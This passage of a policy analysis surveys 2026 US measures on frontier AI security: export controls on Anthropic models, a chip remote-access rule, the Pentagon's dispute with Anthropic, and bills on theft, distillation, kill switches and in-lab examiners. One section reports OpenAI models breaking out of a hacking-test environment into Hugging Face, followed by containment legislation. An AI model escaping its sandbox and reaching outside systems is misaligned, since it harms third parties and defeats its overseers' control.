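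On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the export controls on both models (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). He said the decision followed an evaluation of the risk of diversion "now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

Mayer Brown's lawyers doubted several parts of the legal case:

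- **The model as technology.** If the models themselves were the controlled item, it would be the first time Commerce had controlled a model as such. A Biden-era rule covered weights, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify one.
- **Access as an export.** Commerce had stated in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power.
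- **The worldwide reach.** The military-intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, including China and Russia. Commerce used it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

The second objection looks the most serious, because Commerce still had the three opinions on its website. The lawyers were more sympathetic on the facts, accepting that the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials a basis for seeing a risk from foreign military intelligence.

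Members of Congress also questioned how Commerce reached the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). One Anthropic customer, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. Because Commerce withdrew the letter so quickly, the courts may never decide whether it was lawful, and another lab could receive a similar one.

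Mayer Brown suggested a more predictable method. Commerce could publish the technical features that concern it and place models with those features in a temporary control category, so every developer would know the limit in advance. This would still be licensing and would still regulate who may use a model rather than how well a lab guards it.

The treatment of foreign employees comes closest to a rule about security inside a lab. Keeping foreign nationals away from a model could stop some insiders from stealing it. It would also shut out loyal researchers, some of whom may be defending the lab's systems, and it would not stop an American recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Commerce let Anthropic's foreign staff access Mythos 5 again after two weeks.

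### The November rule on remote access

Commerce addressed remote access again in November, this time to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies that can't import advanced American chips from renting them through data centres in other countries. Unusually, the bureau credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which took effect on November 19.

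Under the rule, a data centre needs a licence for advanced chips that it uses to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Commerce also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China and Russia must identify their end users, as Tang noted in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

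These duties apply to companies that sell chips or run data centres. They don't appear to bind labs for developing models, but they could cover a lab that builds or supplies data centres abroad. Even then, qualifying US-headquartered buyers are excluded from the new licence requirement for the five countries, subject to reporting. The rule seems legally safer than the June letter because it controls the use of chips, which Commerce has regulated for years, and doesn't depend on treating access to a model as an export.

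The rule helps the labs indirectly by making it harder for a Chinese firm to rent machines for a copied model, but it does nothing to stop the copying.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon tried a different kind of leverage in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. The company refused to drop its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, so in March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk and the department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Defence contractors also had to stop using it for Pentagon work. This heavy penalty did not make Anthropic change its terms, and a similar penalty could not have forced it to improve its security either. A San Francisco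 judge found one supply-chain designation unlawful in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld another by two votes to one in September, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. In late November Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), expected the full appeals court to rehear the case.

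## What would Congress require of the labs?

Commerce's letter and the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic both relied on laws that predate concern about frontier models. Since mid-2025, members of Congress have proposed several bills aimed at the labs. The bills that deal mainly with theft would give labs advice they could ignore. Most of the binding bills instead address misuse, when people do harm with a model, and loss of control, when a model does harm on its own.

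### A playbook from the NSA

Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, H.R. 3919, in the House on June 11, 2025. The bill would direct the NSA's AI Security Center to write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending the most capable AI against foreign states and other well-funded thieves. Its broad definition of theft covers taking weights or "core algorithmic insights", as well as "exploitation of public interfaces", which would include distillation.

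The NSA would have to study five things:

- where AI developers and their data centres are vulnerable, especially in ways that ordinary computer systems are not;
- which components or ideas would help a thief most;
- how to detect, prevent and respond to attacks;
- which levels of security, "if any", would need substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI;
- how the government would be involved at those levels, including a "hypothetical initiative" to build such systems in a highly secure government environment.

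The last two items bring the House bill closer to a government project than any other bill on theft, but it provides only for a study. Under a separate clause, the item on security levels does not authorise or require any regulation or enforcement. The findings could still influence later laws, because the NSA would tell Congress at what point it thinks a private company can no longer protect its own models.

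Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced a companion bill that November. *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), as reproduced in the policy database AGORA, leaves both items out. The House bill mentions staff vetting, access controls and counter-espionage only as features of the hypothetical government build. The Senate bill includes them in its ordinary guidance, along with protection against sabotage and weak points in the supply chain, so it would give a private lab more practical help.

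Under both bills, the NSA would report to the House and Senate intelligence committees. It would also produce an unclassified version for companies and a version for the public, and could add a classified annex. The House bill would allow 270 days for the final report, and the Senate bill a year. Only the Senate bill would have the NSA prepare classified material for briefing "service providers", which it does not define. If the term includes the labs, they could learn which foreign services are targeting them and how, which would move the bill towards a classified partnership.

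Neither text would require labs to do anything. The NSA would need a lab's consent even for the interviews and site visits it would use in its research.

### What is already law

AGORA's February 2026 copy of the Senate bill is labeled "not yet enacted". The NSA could still get the assignment through other legislation, because Congress often moves the text of such bills into the annual intelligence authorization, which it tends to pass together with the defense act.

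The clearest security rule for AI companies is in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to draw up a framework of cyber and physical security for the AI it buys, covering risks such as insider threats and theft, and to apply it to contractors. The rule is binding only for companies that want the Pentagon's business. If a lab sells the same weights to the military and other customers, the rule could also protect the weights those customers use, though the lab could avoid much of that effect by keeping a separate copy for military work.

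The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027 was unfinished in mid-October, although the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had admitted an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and that members of both parties responded with a late push for stricter chip export controls in the bill.

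Two smaller measures would strengthen the government's ability to monitor the labs. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In October a bipartisan Senate bill proposed new Pentagon reporting requirements for large AI contractors, but its security guidance would remain voluntary (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

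### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the models was unreleased. OpenAI had failed to contain its own system. The incident involved no foreign government and no theft from OpenAI. Congress then turned its attention to containment.

Within days, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the most powerful models to have a shutdown mechanism and fine companies without one up to $2 million a day. In an emergency such as a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down or limit it. Defying the order could cost $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan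 bill* (2026). CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

More bills on loss of control followed. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act, a broader House bill, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for companies that use AI agents. Those companies would keep an inventory of their agents and tamper-proof logs of what the agents did. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push bidders for federal contracts to meet them, according to Sabin (2026) in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*.

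Containment and protection against theft overlap. Isolated networks, limits on outgoing data and careful logs make it harder both for a spy to get weights out and for a model to reach the internet. A containment rule could therefore improve a lab's defences against theft even if its sponsors never mention spies. A kill switch would not help against theft, because a lab can't shut down a stolen copy running in another country.

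### Review before release

On September 18 Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which is mainly about misuse. Developers of the most powerful models would have to give the NSA full access before release so it could test whether the models would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) contrasts the bill with Executive Order 14409, which lets labs choose whether to offer such access.

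The bill would require labs to let the NSA inspect what their models can do, which is different from inspecting how labs store them. As with the voluntary reviews, the risk of theft would grow if "full access" meant giving the agency its own copy of the weights.

### Guidance on distillation

Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act in October. The bill addresses only the theft of model outputs. It would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps open models improve.

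Harrigan told Johnson (2026), for *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that he believes China is choosing to stay six to 12 months behind and copy American models for 5 to 10 per cent of the cost. He fears that if the American market falters, Chinese companies could use the savings to leap ahead. If he is right about the savings, guidance alone looks like a weak remedy, because the labs already have a strong commercial reason to stop distillation, yet the copying has continued.

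A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee, published on November 20, similarly found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese AI rests on abilities extracted from American models. The committees were mainly investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and they obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

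The committees' longest group of recommendations covers sharing threat information and strengthening defences. They also want to penalise those who extract model outputs illicitly and to build an American alternative to the Chinese models. These recommendations don't bind the labs unless Congress enacts them into law.

Sharing information works well against distillation. A reseller banned by one lab can open accounts at another the same day, so a warning with the account names and payment details is very useful. Sharing is less useful against a spy on the staff, because the lab needs an intelligence agency to tell it that a particular employee is in contact with a foreign service, and the agency may be unwilling to reveal how it knows.

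### Examiners inside the labs

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, proposed placing federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The paper is not a bill and names no sponsor, so its support in Congress is unknown. It addresses theft more directly than most bills do. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and they would check whether a lab's safeguards matched each model's risk and protected it "from theft and misuse".

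The paper compares this to the government's supervision of big banks and nuclear plants. Under the plan, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would first agree on a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards required at each level. They would publish the scale within six months, and it would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Examiners would stay out of content moderation and business decisions. Companies supplying AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would also have to disclose known risks and serious incidents, and could face civil liability for concealing them.

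The SAFE AI Act has a similar arrangement. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft soon after. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare it with two other bills that would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

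| Bill | Who checks the models | How strict |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the labs | Government safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | A licence for each advanced model before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised, Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

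SAFE AI would require models to be tested before a lab uses them internally, as well as before release. The earlier test matters for theft because a model is worth stealing as soon as it works. However, the draft is mainly about misuse and loss of control, and its evaluators' job would be to test models. The examiners in the unsigned paper would also check the labs' security.

### An insider copies the weights

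Suppose an engineer authorized to work on a lab's newest, unreleased model copies its weights over several weeks and gives them to a foreign intelligence service.

Federal law mainly targets the engineer who steals a lab's secrets. Under the Economic Espionage Act, stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. The Act affects the lab only indirectly, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it. A lab with a classified contract must run an insider-threat programme, but that programme is meant to protect the government's secrets. The section 1513 framework could also apply to a lab that supplies the Pentagon, once the department writes it into the contract.

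California law requires more of the labs. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they secure unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders. A lab that doesn't follow its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million. But each lab chooses its own security measures, and it has to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a quiet handover to a spy agency would probably not qualify.

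The federal proposals would change the case in these ways:

| Proposal | Lab's duty before the theft | Lab's duty after the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | None. The NSA would offer advice, including on staff vetting in the Senate version | None. The NSA would offer advice on responding |
| American AI Security Act | Let the NSA test the model before release | None specific to theft |
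| AI Cyber Defense Act | None. The guidance concerns outputs | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Be able to shut the model down | Obey any shutdown order, which would not reach the stolen copy |
| SAFE AI Act | Keep a safety framework and admit evaluators | Report the incident, if the final rules count theft as one |
| November policy paper | Meet the safeguards for the model's hazard level and admit examiners | Disclose a serious incident, if the lab does high-risk defence work |

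Ordinary measures would have had the best chance of stopping this engineer: requiring two people to approve any access to the weights, capping outgoing data, and having someone read the logs. The NSA recommended two-person approval in 2024. Of the proposals in the table, only the policy paper would clearly send an outsider to the lab to check whether it had adopted such measures. Even then, the result would depend on what the agencies wrote into the hazard scale.

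### The argument over mandates

The administration objects that rules would hold the industry back. In September, American officials urged other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach and avoid rules that could reduce profits or change how AI products work, Sabin reported. Harrigan's argument about cost also supports this objection, though he didn't use it against mandates. If American labs already pay for research that Chinese companies copy cheaply, expensive compliance would widen the cost gap.

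The policy analyst Adam Thierer raised another objection in October, arguing that no national framework could be effective unless Democrats agreed to override state rules on frontier models (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Some senators had been working on a bill that would have overridden state AI laws in exchange for federal requirements. A September draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models and imposed a duty of care on AI companies (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

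The sponsors of SAFE AI reject the trade. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" and argues that no industry gets to police itself. Maloy makes the more modest case that companies should show they have done their homework, and that the bill would give them clear rules while leaving room for Utah's own safeguards. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups added that when transparency is voluntary, companies disclose only what they choose to.

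Both sides are mostly arguing about dangerous models. Theft is a different case because a lab has its own reasons to prevent it, since it could lose customers and its lead. But the lab would suffer only part of the harm to the country if a foreign military got the weights, so it will tend to buy enough security to protect its business, which may be much less than it needs against a foreign intelligence service. That gap is the best argument for requiring labs to secure their weights, and it would justify a narrower law than the ones the sponsors have written.

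Hashim and Irwin predicted in October that none of the AI bills then proposed would pass in 2026. Any that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. They would still need Republican votes to reach the 60 that most Senate legislation requires, and many more to override a veto. If SAFE AI became law in the spring of 2027, the Commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the law's other requirements would not apply until 18 months later, in the autumn of 2028.
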